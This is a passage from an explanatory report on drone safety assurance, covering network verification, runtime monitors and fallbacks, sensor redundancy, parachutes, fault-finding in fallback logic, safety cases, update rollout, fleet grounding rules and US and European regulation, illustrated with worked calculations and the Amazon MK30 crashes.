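advantage of climbing = 1 + u − 0.3b

Since u can't be negative and 0.3b can't exceed 0.9, the advantage of climbing is always at least 0.1. The network therefore recommends a climb for every permitted input, which no number of simulations could prove.

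A real network has many such units, each of which can be at zero or above. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Verification software can rule out huge groups of them at once, but the computation required can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

Stating what to prove is the harder problem. ACAS Xu takes a few inputs, such as distance and speed, so an engineer can define "the other aircraft is below" with simple inequalities. Nobody has a comparable formula that defines every picture containing a cable. Testers can prove that a detector's answer stays the same when the pixels of one picture change slightly, but this gives little assurance about a different cable in a different garden.

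A proof about a network also assumes that its inputs are correct, and it doesn't cover wind, radio delays or the aircraft's response. Proofs about the whole system exist, but they usually require a simplified model of how everything moves. At Pendleton, engineers might have proved that the software never stops the propellers unless the estimated height is close to zero, but both drones would still have fallen because the estimate was wrong.

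## Catching trouble in flight and getting down safely

Simulation, test flights and proofs will always leave some edge cases undiscovered, so a drone also needs protection during flight. A runtime monitor is software that checks the drone's behaviour and inputs and raises an alarm if either looks abnormal. The alarm then triggers a fallback, such as hovering or landing. The monitor can also raise a false alarm, and the fallback can then crash a drone that was in no danger.

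### What a monitor can watch

The simplest monitor compares wind, position, height and tilt with the declared operating conditions. Its rules are hand-written, so engineers can check them line by line. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a model that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 artificial pictures meant for training the model were inside the declared conditions, and the researchers discarded the rest. A drone builder could make the same check before training. But these rules can't detect fog, because the aircraft's position and tilt are the same in fog as in clear air.

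A second kind of monitor checks whether a picture resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues measured four properties of each picture, including its brightness and the number of edges in it, and rejected any picture with an extreme value. This should catch a picture washed out by glare. But it would accept a picture of a pond with ordinary brightness, and it would reject some odd-looking pictures that the model handles well.

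The third monitor that Dario and colleagues built checks values inside the model. During training, it records the range of certain internal values when the model is right, and in flight it rejects any answer whose values fall outside those ranges. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains why this might help. A picture can look normal and produce a confident answer even though the features that the model relies on are missing. The pond that a model labels as paving with 99.97 percent confidence could be such a case. However, the monitor checks only the values behind objects that the model reports, so it cannot catch a cable that the model misses.

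Another approach is for a monitor to watch what the drone does instead of the pictures. Erratic commands may reveal trouble whatever its cause, and the monitor doesn't need access to the software that produced them.

### Hesitation as a warning sign

Khatiri and colleagues tested this idea with a monitor called Superialist. It tracks only the heading that the obstacle-avoidance software commands. Their simulated PX4 drone has one forward-facing camera and must turn to look around, so it swings back and forth when it can't settle on a route.

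Superialist uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct them. The network receives 25 headings covering five seconds of flight. The researchers trained it on 17,191 such windows of calm flight, so it reconstructs calm flight accurately and erratic flight badly:

reconstruction error = average of (commanded heading − reconstructed heading)²

alarm if the error, averaged over four overlapping windows, exceeds 0.3

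The averaging prevents an alarm at every ordinary turn, which causes only a brief peak in the error.

The researchers simulated more than 5,000 flights past box-shaped obstacles. Three of the researchers then labelled 731 flights by hand, marking each flight as safe or unsafe and the drone's decisions as steady or erratic. They counted a flight as unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path that looked likely to end in a collision. Of the labelled flights, 189 came from a search designed to produce varied behaviour and 542 from the original SURREALIST experiments.

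| | Varied set | SURREALIST set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights with erratic decisions | 64% | 89% |
| Flights with erratic decisions that were unsafe | 50% | 74% |
| Alarms that were right about erratic decisions (precision) | 90% | 96% |
| Flights with erratic decisions that raised an alarm (recall) | 84% | 93% |
| Alarms that were right about danger (precision) | 43% | 74% |
| Unsafe flights that raised an alarm (recall) | 52% | 87% |
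| Average time from first alarm to coming within 1 m | 50.2 s | 42.4 s |

Superialist therefore detects hesitation very well but predicts danger only moderately well. Better training wouldn't close most of that gap, because many drones that hesitated eventually found a safe path.

The unsafe flights without hesitation matter more. They made up 9 of the 25 unsafe flights in the varied set (36 percent) and 15 of the 138 in the other. In these flights the drone chose a bad path and followed it steadily. A drone that has failed to detect a cable would probably also fly steadily, since its planner has no obstacle to react to. The simulated obstacles were large boxes, and the search made them hard to get around rather than hard to see. For a fleet whose main danger is thin cables, the share of unsafe flights without hesitation could be well above 36 percent.

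The warning times were long because the drone spent most of a minute after the first alarm looking for a way through. It was then about 3.5 m from the nearest obstacle on average when the alarm came. Four overlapping windows cover 12.5 seconds, in which an MK30 at top cruising speed flies about 410 m. Superialist therefore suits slow flight close to obstacles, such as the last descent into a garden. It is unproven even there, because the simulations had no wind and the researchers flew no real drone. A drone with cameras on every side might also hesitate without turning.

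### How many alarms are real

A quarter of the flights in the SURREALIST set were unsafe. The share is far smaller on real deliveries, so an alarm from the same detector is more likely to be false there.

Suppose one flight in 10,000 is dangerous. A monitor detects 90 percent of the dangerous flights and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the safe ones. A million flights then divide up like this:

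| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous flights | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 safe flights | 9,999 | 989,901 |

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9 percent

At a base with 1,000 flights a day, this monitor would raise ten false alarms a day and a real one about every 11 days. Even if it caught every dangerous flight, still only 1 percent of its alarms would be real, because safe flights so heavily outnumber dangerous ones.

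Superialist raised an alarm on 17 of 164 safe flights in one set and 42 of 404 in the other, about 10 percent in both. With that false alarm rate and 87 percent detection, only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real if one flight in 10,000 were dangerous. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the test flights were designed to be difficult. In the calm data used for training, only four flights crossed the alarm threshold, and all four were erratic.

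At these rates, a fallback that is too risky would cause more crashes than it prevents. Suppose every dangerous flight would crash without help, for a total of 100 crashes per million flights. The monitor triggers the fallback 10,089 times in those million flights. If the fallback crashes the drone once in 1,000 uses, the total falls to about 20 crashes, including the 10 that the monitor missed. If it crashes the drone once in 50 uses, the total rises to about 212, and the drone would be safer without the monitor. The break-even point is one crash in 112 uses, equal to the share of alarms that are real.

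A fallback can also be expensive even if the drone doesn't crash. According to FLYING, Amazon sends a recovery team to collect a drone after an incident, and few companies would want to do this ten times a day because of false alarms. It therefore makes sense for the drone to start with a mild response, such as slowing down, and take stronger action only if the alarm continues.

*Fly0* (2026) describes a research drone that follows written instructions and responds in stages when the software that identifies its target is late with an update. The drone keeps flying toward the target's last known position for up to four seconds, then hovers. If the software is still unavailable after ten seconds, the drone returns home or lands. The right delays depend on the drone's speed, because an MK30 at top cruising speed would fly 130 m in the first four seconds.

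Requiring two monitors to agree also reduces false alarms. If two monitors like the one above err independently, both raise a false alarm on only 1 safe flight in 10,000. Together they catch 81 of the 100 dangerous flights, nine fewer than one monitor alone, and raise about 100 false alarms, so 45 percent of the alarms are real. If the same glare causes half of each monitor's false alarms, however, there are about 5,000 joint false alarms and less than 2 percent of the alarms are real.

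Builders also need to check whether a false-alarm rate is per flight or per picture. Suppose a monitor checks four properties of each picture, and each check rejects the most extreme 1 percent of ordinary pictures. If the properties are independent, the monitor rejects 3.9 percent of ordinary pictures. A ten-minute flight with ten pictures a second has 6,000 pictures, so it would average about 236 false alarms. The monitor could wait for several rejections in a row before raising an alarm, but it would then react later to real danger.

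### Sensors that check each other

If two height sensors disagree, the software can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which one. With three sensors, it can take the middle value. If they read 217, 215 and 0 feet, the software uses 215, and the false reading of 0 has no effect.

Now suppose that two of the three sensors are lidars in the same cloud of dust. The readings are 0, 0 and 217 feet, so the middle value is 0 and the vote rejects the only correct reading. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, because copies of the same one tend to share faults. *GURU* cites similar experience from nuclear power, where the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs.

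Two sensors can be linked even if neither affects the other. Suppose dust is present on 1 percent of flights, and each of two sensors fails on a tenth of the dusty flights and never in clean air. Each sensor then fails on 1 flight in 1,000. An engineer who assumed independence would multiply the two rates:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

But the sensors fail only in dust, so the correct calculation starts with the chance of dust:

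1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in 10,000

Both sensors therefore fail together 100 times as often as the engineer expected, even though their failures within the dust cloud are independent. If the dust that blinds one always blinds the other, the rate of joint failure is 1 in 1,000 and the second sensor adds no protection. A team can put both sensors in a dust chamber and count how often they fail together, which separate records of each sensor's failures won't show.

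The extra sensor doesn't have to be very accurate. A barometer estimates height from air pressure, and changes in the weather can shift its reading by tens of feet. That is too inaccurate for a landing but good enough to show that a drone at 217 feet is not on the ground. Dust and rain affect a barometer differently from a lidar, so it would do the same job as the contact switches that Amazon left off the MK30.

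The check that a Kalman filter uses to catch jumps in satellite fixes could also reject a lidar height that suddenly drops from 217 feet to zero. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies a related check to the points that a vision model finds on a runway.

Extra hardware adds weight and uses power. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes an architecture for drones above 10 kg, with the monitor on separate hardware. The MK30 is well above that weight, but Wing's Hummingbird, at about 7 kg, is below it.

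### A simple controller in reserve

Runtime assurance lets engineers fly a drone with software they don't fully trust, as long as simpler software they do trust can take over in time. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to a 1998 design called Simplex, which its developers later described as using simplicity to control complexity.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) is the industry standard for this method. It calls the untrusted part the complex function, which could be a learned planner or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. Four trusted parts surround it: an input manager that checks the incoming data, a safety monitor that watches for trouble, a recovery function that can fly the aircraft safely, and a switch that selects which commands reach the controls.

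The monitor has to switch while the recovery function still has room to work. For a drone approaching the edge of its permitted area, the condition might be:

switch when distance to the edge ≤ speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + margin

Suppose the switch takes one second, the drone can brake at 3 m/s² and the margin is 10 m. At 10 m/s, the monitor must switch at least 37 m from the edge. At the MK30's top cruising speed, it must switch about 220 m from the edge. The same formula gives the maximum safe speed for a drone that avoids obstacles. If its sensors can't detect a crane until it is 100 m away, the drone must fly at no more than about 20 m/s to stop in time.

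ASTM's standard separates this trigger point from the final limit, such as the edge. Crossing the trigger point starts the recovery, and crossing the final limit means the whole system has failed. If the two are too close together, a gust can carry the drone over the edge during the recovery. If they are too far apart, the recovery function takes over on many flights that were safe. The standard calls for designers to specify an acceptable false-alarm rate but includes no recommended figure.

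Control can also flip rapidly between the two pieces of software when the drone hovers near the trigger point. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, the trusted controller might take over 37 m from the edge and hand back control only once the drone is 50 m away.

The standard restricts flying to conditions in which the protection works:

covered conditions = conditions in which some monitor works **and** some recovery function works

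If the monitor works in light rain but the emergency landing has only been shown to work in dry air, the drone isn't covered in light rain. Checking for such gaps before release is probably the most useful part of the standard for someone judging a drone, because it reveals conditions in which the drone can detect a problem but hasn't been shown to respond safely.

Another advantage, according to Nagarajan and colleagues, is that a company could update the complex function without repeating most of the approval work, because the trusted parts stay the same. But those parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. ASTM warns designers not to use the method to excuse a badly designed complex function.

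A good switching rule is hard to find. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that simple formulas run quickly, but their guarantees are only as accurate as the calculations behind them and can become too cautious. It also describes an earlier drone design with several layers of fallback, whose developers gave no proof that the layers were safe together.

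Runtime assurance works best when the danger is easy to calculate. An automatic system on US Air Force F-16s takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then gives it back to the pilot. In this case, the complex function being monitored is the human pilot. The German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone ends the flight if the drone crosses a virtual boundary, so that it can't reach a populated area. Both systems can compare a position with a map. No equally simple check exists for a cable that isn't on any map, and Dario and colleagues note that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks.

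### Emergency landings and parachutes

Amazon designed the MK30's "safe contingent landing" for unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, and for rare cases when several systems fail, according to FLYING. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its perception system to find a clear spot. Amazon rehearses this with blocked landing areas and fog.

The landing worked after the cable strike in Waco. But such a landing depends on perception, which may be what has just failed. If dust on a lens triggered the landing, the drone has to use that same lens to choose a garden to land in. An operator could reduce this problem by surveying a few emergency landing sites along each route. The drone would then need only its position to reach one, though a car might be parked there.

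A parachute needs neither a landing site nor working motors, but it takes time and height to open. If it takes two seconds, the drone falls about 20 m first. A parachute that slow couldn't help a drone at the MK30's delivery height of 13 feet (4 m), or one that had just hit a cable in most gardens.

A parachute could help a great deal at cruising height. If it slowed a fully loaded MK30 to 5 m per second, the drone would land with about 350 foot-pounds of energy, compared with about 18,000 for an unbraked fall from 217 feet. That is still 14 times the 25 foot-pound limit in the US rules for flights over people, so it could badly injure someone. The descent from 60 m would also take 12 seconds, during which a 20-knot wind would carry the drone more than 120 m, perhaps onto a road.

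Opening the parachute by mistake turns a good flight into an uncontrolled descent, so its trigger needs a much lower false-alarm rate than a command to hover. The trigger also should not rely on the sensors that may have caused the emergency. At Pendleton, a parachute set to open only when the height reading was low and the motors were running would not have opened. An accelerometer could have triggered the parachute, because its reading drops close to zero when a drone starts to fall freely, regardless of the lidar reading.

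### What a remote supervisor can add

ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the recovery function. Test teams often do this by having a safety pilot ready to take the controls. This is a much weaker safeguard when one person supervises many drones.

Khatiri and colleagues mention an approval under which one pilot may watch up to 20 flights at once. If each flight lasts ten minutes, that pilot could watch 120 flights an hour. The monitor in the worked example would then give the pilot a false alarm about every 50 minutes and a real one about every 93 hours. After correctly dismissing a hundred alarms in a row, the pilot may well dismiss the next one even if it is real. A supervisor can still help a hovering drone, for example by choosing a landing site from its pictures.

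The supervisor also has to know what the drone is doing. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* describes a 2020 crash in which unreliable satellite and compass signals made a drone switch automatically to a mode that no longer held its position. The operator didn't realise at first that the mode had changed, and lost control.

### Faults in the fallback itself

The January 2026 fuzzing study of mode changes examined this kind of handover in Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that the researchers' own group had developed over eight years. Some of the faults the study found recurred on a real six-rotor drone. Drone Response has two layers that each keep track of the flight. The upper layer runs the mission, and the PX4 autopilot below it has its own modes and fallbacks. The layers can interfere with each other even when each works correctly. For example, developers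 might set the upper layer to respond after 20 seconds without a radio signal and the autopilot after 60.

The researchers wrote three sets of tests, covering operators who take control, fallback commands during a mission, and drones that cross a virtual boundary. A program varied the timing and conditions, flew each test in simulation and used a decision tree to judge the result. Of 11,160 tests, which took 248 hours of computing, 77 failed, and the program grouped these failures into 11 suspected faults. The researchers reviewed the faults with the system's lead architect and found that eight were real and three were mistakes in the decision tree.

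One fault made the drone ignore an operator who tried to take control during takeoff. Whether it appeared depended on timing:

| Delay before the operator's command | Runs in which the drone ignored it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 to 1 second | 100% |
| 1 to 5 seconds | 65% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 0% |

A test pilot who always waited six seconds would have missed this failure. In other cases, the drone ignored a command to land while it was hovering, or a command to return home during takeoff, a situation that no written requirement covered. Noise in the satellite signal could also make the drone alternate between landing and taking off.

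The study covers only one drone system, and its 77 failed runs can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in normal use, because the researchers chose the tests to cause failures. But the study weakens the common assumption that a person can always take over. In three of the four faults that recurred in real flights, the drone ignored a command to hand over control, land or return.

*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reported a broader search by AI agents, language models that could read the source code of PX4 and ArduPilot and run tests. One agent suggested possible logic flaws, where the software runs normally but does the wrong thing. A second wrote a test for each and ran it in simulation, and a third compared the flight log with the predicted misbehaviour.

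| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Flaws proposed by the first agent | 428 |
| Left after removing those that need special hardware to test | 193 |
| Reported after simulation and log analysis | 147 |
| Confirmed by two human experts | 107 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 105 |

All 105 were previously unknown. More than half (57) involved poor handling of commands, such as accepting a nonsensical value. Another 29 came from parts of the software holding conflicting information, and in 8 a safeguard was missing or faulty.

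Several failures were in the fallbacks. A drone could report that it was holding position while it continued to its next waypoint, so an operator who paused it to avoid an obstacle would think the pause had worked. The return function could take a drone to a home point inside a no-fly zone. In a narrow gap between two no-fly zones, the recovery from one could push the drone into the other and back again, even though each recovery was reasonable by itself.

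The experts rejected 40 of the 147 reported flaws, so the method still needs human review, but finding 105 real flaws is well worth that effort. The agents also needed help to find the right code. In a preliminary test, the language model GPT-5.4 found one of the flaws in all three attempts when the researchers gave it only the relevant pieces of code, but missed it every time when they gave it the complete source files. The search left out sensor drivers and low-level flight control, so it wouldn't have found a fault like the one at Pendleton.

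Liang and colleagues also compared their log-reading agent with an existing anomaly detector that looks for unusual speeds and accelerations. On 25 logs with a real flaw and 25 without, the agent found 19 of the flaws and raised 3 false alarms, while the anomaly detector found 4 and raised 15 false alarms. A drone that flies smoothly to the wrong place has normal speeds and accelerations. A monitor that checks only motion is therefore unlikely to catch a faulty fallback, so builders have to find these faults before release.

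Fallback logic is easier to test thoroughly than perception because there are far fewer cases. A drone with six flight modes, six events that trigger a fallback and three possible delays has 108 combinations. If a second event can interrupt the first fallback, the number rises to 1,944. At five minutes per simulation, one computer could run them all in a week.

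## Deciding on release, updates and reporting

A builder who has run all these tests still has to decide whether the drone may fly over people's homes. The evidence includes simulated crashes, flight hours, false-alarm counts and survey records, and no formula turns it into a yes or no. The builder can organize it in a safety case, a written argument that sets out a claim, the reasons it should hold, the evidence for each step and the remaining doubt. UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case.

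Safety cases can also be badly flawed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft type with decades of service was safe. A drone company also writes its own safety case, usually with a launch date in mind, so it should pay someone outside the project to look for flaws in it.

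### A safety case for temporary obstacles

A builder might claim that, on approved routes in daylight, the drone hits a temporary obstacle on no more than 1 in 10 million deliveries. That would use about a quarter of the total crash allowance worked out earlier from a limit of one expected death a year. The claim has two parts:

strikes per delivery = chance that an unmapped obstacle stands in the path × chance that the drone then hits it

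If an unmapped crane stands in the path on 1 in 100,000 flights, keeping crane strikes to 1 in 10 million flights means the drone can hit at most 1 in 100 of the cranes it meets. By the rule of three, 300 encounters without a strike would support that limit. The encounters have to vary, because 300 passes at one crane from one side are closer to a single test.

More frequent surveys make the target easier to meet. With scans six hours apart, a crane that goes up at a random moment stands unnoticed for three hours on average. Hourly scans reduce this to half an hour, which makes encounters with unnoticed cranes six times rarer. The drone can then hit 6 in 100 of the cranes it encounters and still meet the target, so 50 encounters without a collision are enough.

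The rest of the case might look like this, with invented results.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The survey finds whatever is standing at the time | Crews find test masts that a colleague put up without telling them | Cranes that go up between scans | Restrict: hourly scans, no routes over active building sites |
| The sensors detect a crane in time to stop | Flights toward real cranes from many directions | Thin booms show up only at 100 m | Restrict: no faster than 20 m/s where cranes are likely |
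| The sensors also work in rain | None | Unknown | Restrict: dry weather only |
| The planner avoids what the sensors detect | 300 encounters, mostly simulated | In four of them the drone turned into the boom, and nobody knows why | Block release |
| One strike doesn't lead to another | A test in which one drone stops sending data | Other drones kept taking off | Block release |
| The tests used the software due for release | Build records | Two sensor settings changed afterwards | Block until the affected tests pass again |

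A restriction works only if the operator can recognise the dangerous condition in time to avoid it, as with rain, darkness or building sites. It can't prevent a repeat of an unexplained turn into a boom, because nobody knows which flights to cancel.

After the Tolleson crashes, Amazon in effect addressed the first row. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that the company ruled out a problem with the drones or their technology the day after the crashes. It resumed deliveries a day later, on October 3, with "enhanced visual landscape inspections" for cranes. Better surveys were a sensible restriction, but Amazon had advertised the MK30's perception system as a way to detect and avoid obstacles, and neither drone avoided the crane. If the drones worked as designed, the design didn't reliably handle a crane boom in clear daylight, and the safety argument depends almost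 entirely on the survey. Amazon has not published its internal review, so outsiders can't check whether it addressed the second and fourth rows.

### What to test again after an update

Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but few companies could afford it. The choice depends on what the change can affect.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any change | Every test that an earlier version failed, several times each, and all combinations of flight mode and fallback |
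| Sensor settings or the height filter | Rain, dust and fog, with all the height sensors running together |
| A retrained perception model | The whole set of test pictures, including ordinary clear-weather ones |
| The planner | A new search for crashes, because the old search looked for the old planner's weaknesses |
| Mode changes or fallbacks | Operator commands at many different delays |

The first row is cheaper than it looks. The 108 fallback combinations in the earlier example take one computer nine hours.

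Engineers tend to underestimate how much of a system a change can affect. At Pendleton, an update to the altitude sensing led to the motors shutting down, so a team that retested only the sensor's accuracy in clear air would have missed the problem. It also helps to run the new software on board without letting it control the drone, while the old version flies, and to review every moment when the two would have done different things. This works well for perception but less well for a planner, because the drone doesn't carry out the new planner's choices and the team can't see their results.

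### Releasing in stages

With 6,000 flights a day, an update that causes a crash on 1 in 1,000 flights would cause about six crashes on the first day if the whole fleet used it. If only 1 percent of flights used it, the first crash would come after about 17 days on average, and the company could withdraw the update after one accident.

A team might require 3,000 clean flights at the first stage and then 30,000 at 10 percent of the fleet, with each stage taking 50 days. An update with a fault that causes a crash on 1 in 1,000 flights has only a 5 percent chance of getting through the first stage. Staged release gives little protection against rare new faults, though. A fault that causes a crash on 1 in 100,000 flights has a 72 percent chance of getting through both stages.

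The stages also need to include the conditions that the update affects. For example, 100 days in a dry Arizona spring would not test a new rain filter.

Delay can lead to more crashes when the update is itself a safety repair. If the old software crashes on 1 in 50,000 flights, there will be about 11 crashes in those 100 days that the new version might have prevented. It is usually better to keep the stages and, until the repair has been through them, cancel flights that could trigger the old fault, such as those in dust.

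### When to stop the whole fleet

A company should write its stopping rules before it launches, when no deliveries are waiting. The simplest rule, which was missing at Tolleson, is that when a drone stops sending data, the company holds every departure on that drone's route until someone knows why.

A second crash soon after the first is a reason to ground more drones. In a fleet that makes 6,000 flights a day, spread evenly around the clock, and crashes once per 300,000 flights, unrelated crashes would come about 50 days apart on average. The chance of one in the ten minutes after another would be about 1 in 7,200. Two crashes that close together almost certainly have the same cause, which may also affect every other drone running the same software.

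A single event also justifies grounding every drone with that software if the motors shut down in the air, the drone takes off without a command, or a fallback makes things worse. The drone has done something its builders thought impossible, so part of their safety case is wrong. The company can also stop flights before a drone crashes if it sees a warning sign, such as two height sensors that normally disagree on 1 flight in 5,000 beginning to disagree on 1 in 500.

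Stopping departures is safer than ordering every drone down at once. That fleet would have about 42 drones in the air, and an emergency landing in an unfamiliar garden may be riskier than finishing the flight. Before restarting, the company should be able to reproduce the failure, show that the repair prevents it and explain why the earlier tests missed it. If it can't, it can restart with a restriction that would have prevented the accident even if it is wrong about the cause.

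### What authorities ask for

SORA, the JARUS method whose numerical targets appeared earlier, is also an approval process. The operator describes the flights, scores the risk to people below and the risk to crewed aircraft, and combines the scores into one of six levels. For a drone up to 3 m across, flying at no more than 35 m/s over 1,500 people per square kilometre, the ground score is 6, which leads to at least level V. A parachute that the authority accepts could lower the score to 5 and the level to IV. In the European Union, a drop to level IV would remove the need for a full design certificate from EASA, which levels V and VI require.

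The level then determines how well the operator must support its claim to meet each safety objective. A declaration is enough for the least demanding objectives, others need evidence, and the most demanding need a check by a third party. The current version, 2.5, requires operators to define the environmental conditions for safe flight, but it has no separate test for learned components or rare inputs. Its requirements for avoiding other traffic concern crewed aircraft, so meeting them does not show that a drone can avoid obstacles such as cranes.

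EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning is the most specific official treatment of rare inputs. It calls a situation an edge case if it is rare on one parameter of the operating conditions, and a corner case if it is rare on at least two, like the day with strong wind, light rain and little clearance. Developers have to show that their data cover the operating conditions, test the model on both kinds of case, and monitor during operation whether inputs stay within the limits. The approach works only if someone has listed the right parameters. If nobody listed "reflective surface", a pond that looks like paving would count as neither an edge case nor a corner case. The guidance covers only systems that assist or work with a person, not those that act alone. EASA published a first formal proposal on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025.

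The standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been jointly writing a development process for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983 or ED-324. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. Like EASA's guidance, it ties the training data to declared operating conditions. Its first edition covers only models that learn from labelled examples and don't change in use, so it suits an obstacle detector but doesn't cover a planner trained by trial and error, like the one in Panda's study.

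The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from July 2024, is a plan, not a rule. It separates AI that is fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, and proposes starting with low-risk uses and relying on industry standards. It sets no test or threshold for rare inputs, so a US builder has to borrow from EASA or write its own.

### What Part 108 would change

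Part 108, the proposed US rule for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, has been under White House regulatory review since July 10, 2026. The FAA missed Congress's December 7 deadline, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, and the review was still under way on December 8. The rule's terms may still change.

Under the proposal, manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards that the FAA accepts, set operating limits and declare that the design complies. According to Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108*, the manufacturer would take on full liability with that declaration. The FAA says manufacturers would also have to keep their test data and a record of every configuration. An investigator could then find out which software a crashed drone was running and how its maker had tested it. Declaring compliance should be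 much faster than the certification process that took applicants years. The weakness is that a manufacturer could comply without testing for hazards the standard leaves out, which could include an unmapped crane.

The proposal would require operators to identify and reduce the hazards on their routes, but its detection requirements cover only aircraft. Drones would have to detect aircraft that broadcast their position. They would have to detect other aircraft only in the busy airspace around larger airports, according to AOPA. The Pilot Institute, a training company, objected that the collision-avoidance requirements omit ground hazards such as cranes, and cited Tolleson, as DroneXL (2025) reported. The company also warned that the limits on manual control would prevent a person from taking over when satellite positioning fails.

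Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which brings closer FAA oversight and requires a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards. Smaller ones would need only a permit. Operators would report each drone's total flight hours, unplanned landings and losses of control. If the FAA publishes these figures, people could calculate failure rates per flight hour, which would fill one of the worst gaps in the public record.

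### How a near miss reaches other operators, or doesn't

Current US rules mostly require reports when a drone causes injury or damage. Under Part 107, a pilot must report a crash that causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness or more than $500 of damage to someone else's property, according to the FAA's *Section 8. Other Information and Best Practices*. The NTSB counts an event as an accident if it kills or seriously injures someone, or if a drone with an airworthiness certificate suffers substantial damage. Any midair collision must also be reported to the NTSB. The NTSB's damage test used to apply only to drones of at least 300 pounds, according to *Accident and Serious Incident Reports*. When the NTSB proposed dropping the minimum weight, the drone industry association AUVSI asked it to keep a minimum and to investigate only when damage exceeded $500, according to DRONELIFE.

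European law has a separate category, the serious incident, for near misses in which an accident was highly probable, whether or not anything broke. The probability of an accident is a better guide than damage to how much people can learn from an event, but someone has to notice the event first.

The FAA collects reports of smaller events from companies in some of its partnership programmes. Its *UAS Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* lists 14 kinds, including a parachute that fails to open, a landing outside the planned area and a lost satellite signal. The form often includes a question about what the operator changed afterwards, and the FAA promises not to use the answers to punish anyone. The FAA combines the reports to help set standards, but the guide doesn't describe any way for one company to see another's reports. If a drone passes three feet from a cable without detecting it, the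 near miss triggers no response, so the operator has nothing to report.

Crewed aviation shares far more information about failures. Airlines and repair stations send the FAA about 58,000 reports of faults and defects a year, and each takes about five minutes to file, according to the FAA's *Service Difficulty Report* (2025). Anyone can search the reports, and if they reveal a dangerous pattern, the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of the affected type. Pilots and controllers can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before publishing the reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalise people for honest mistakes they report this way.

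Part 108 would extend fault reporting to drones. An operator with a certificate would report to the drone's manufacturer any failure that causes a loss of control or communication, and the reports would not go into the FAA's searchable database. Reporting to the manufacturer makes sense for an operator that buys its drones, because the manufacturer can fix the fault for all its customers. But Amazon both builds and operates the MK30, so it would be reporting to itself. The FAA would still receive Amazon's separate reports of unplanned landings and losses of control, but other companies would see those reports only if the FAA shared them.

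Companies have reasons to keep incidents secret. A detailed report can help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer, and removing the company's name may not hide much when so few companies deliver by drone. A report of a 78-pound aircraft that drops parcels from 13 feet is clearly about Amazon. But a useful warning needs little of the sensitive detail. After Waco, "struck an undetected cable while climbing from a garden" would have been enough for another operator to review how its own drones leave a delivery. Secrecy can also prevent investigators from finding the cause of an accident. After a camera drone crashed through a third-floor window in Bergen in 2022 and slightly injured someone inside, investigators couldn't establish why the pilot lost control, partly because the manufacturer didn't provide adequate help in time.

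### The dispute over how fast to go

Pilots' groups regard the crane strikes as a warning about the whole proposed rule. AOPA declined to speculate about the cause, but told the FAA that two crashes into the same crane suggest "a systemic problem exists that must be examined and addressed", FLYING reported. AOPA is more worried about crewed aircraft, because the proposal would give drones the right of way in much of the airspace over aircraft that don't broadcast their position. More than 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system to power a standard transmitter. AOPA wants drones to detect every aircraft and the FAA to issue a revised proposal before a final rule.

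The crane is fair evidence for part of this because it broadcast nothing, so the drones had to rely on their own sensors, as they would with a crop duster that has no transmitter. But an aircraft moves and looks different from a crane, so the same sensors might do better or worse with one. The National Business Aviation Association proposes that all aircraft share their position, which it says would make new right-of-way rules unnecessary. That could work well between aircraft but would not help drones avoid cranes and cables.

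Drone companies argue that they have already shown they can fly safely. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* says the system of individual waivers has limited their growth and slowed innovation. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation, argues the proposal merely formalises flights that waivers already allow and has strong safety margins. Wing and Zipline, another delivery company, had together made more than 2 million deliveries by November 2025.

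Supporters also compare drones with the cars and vans they replace. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2024, so a six-mile round trip to a shop causes about one death per 14 million trips. The suburban drone in the earlier example is much safer, with about one death per 62 million deliveries. But a van that drives half a mile for each parcel causes about one death per 170 million deliveries, which makes the drone's death rate almost three times the van's. The comparison also treats the deaths of people who chose to drive the same as those of bystanders who did not choose to take a risk.

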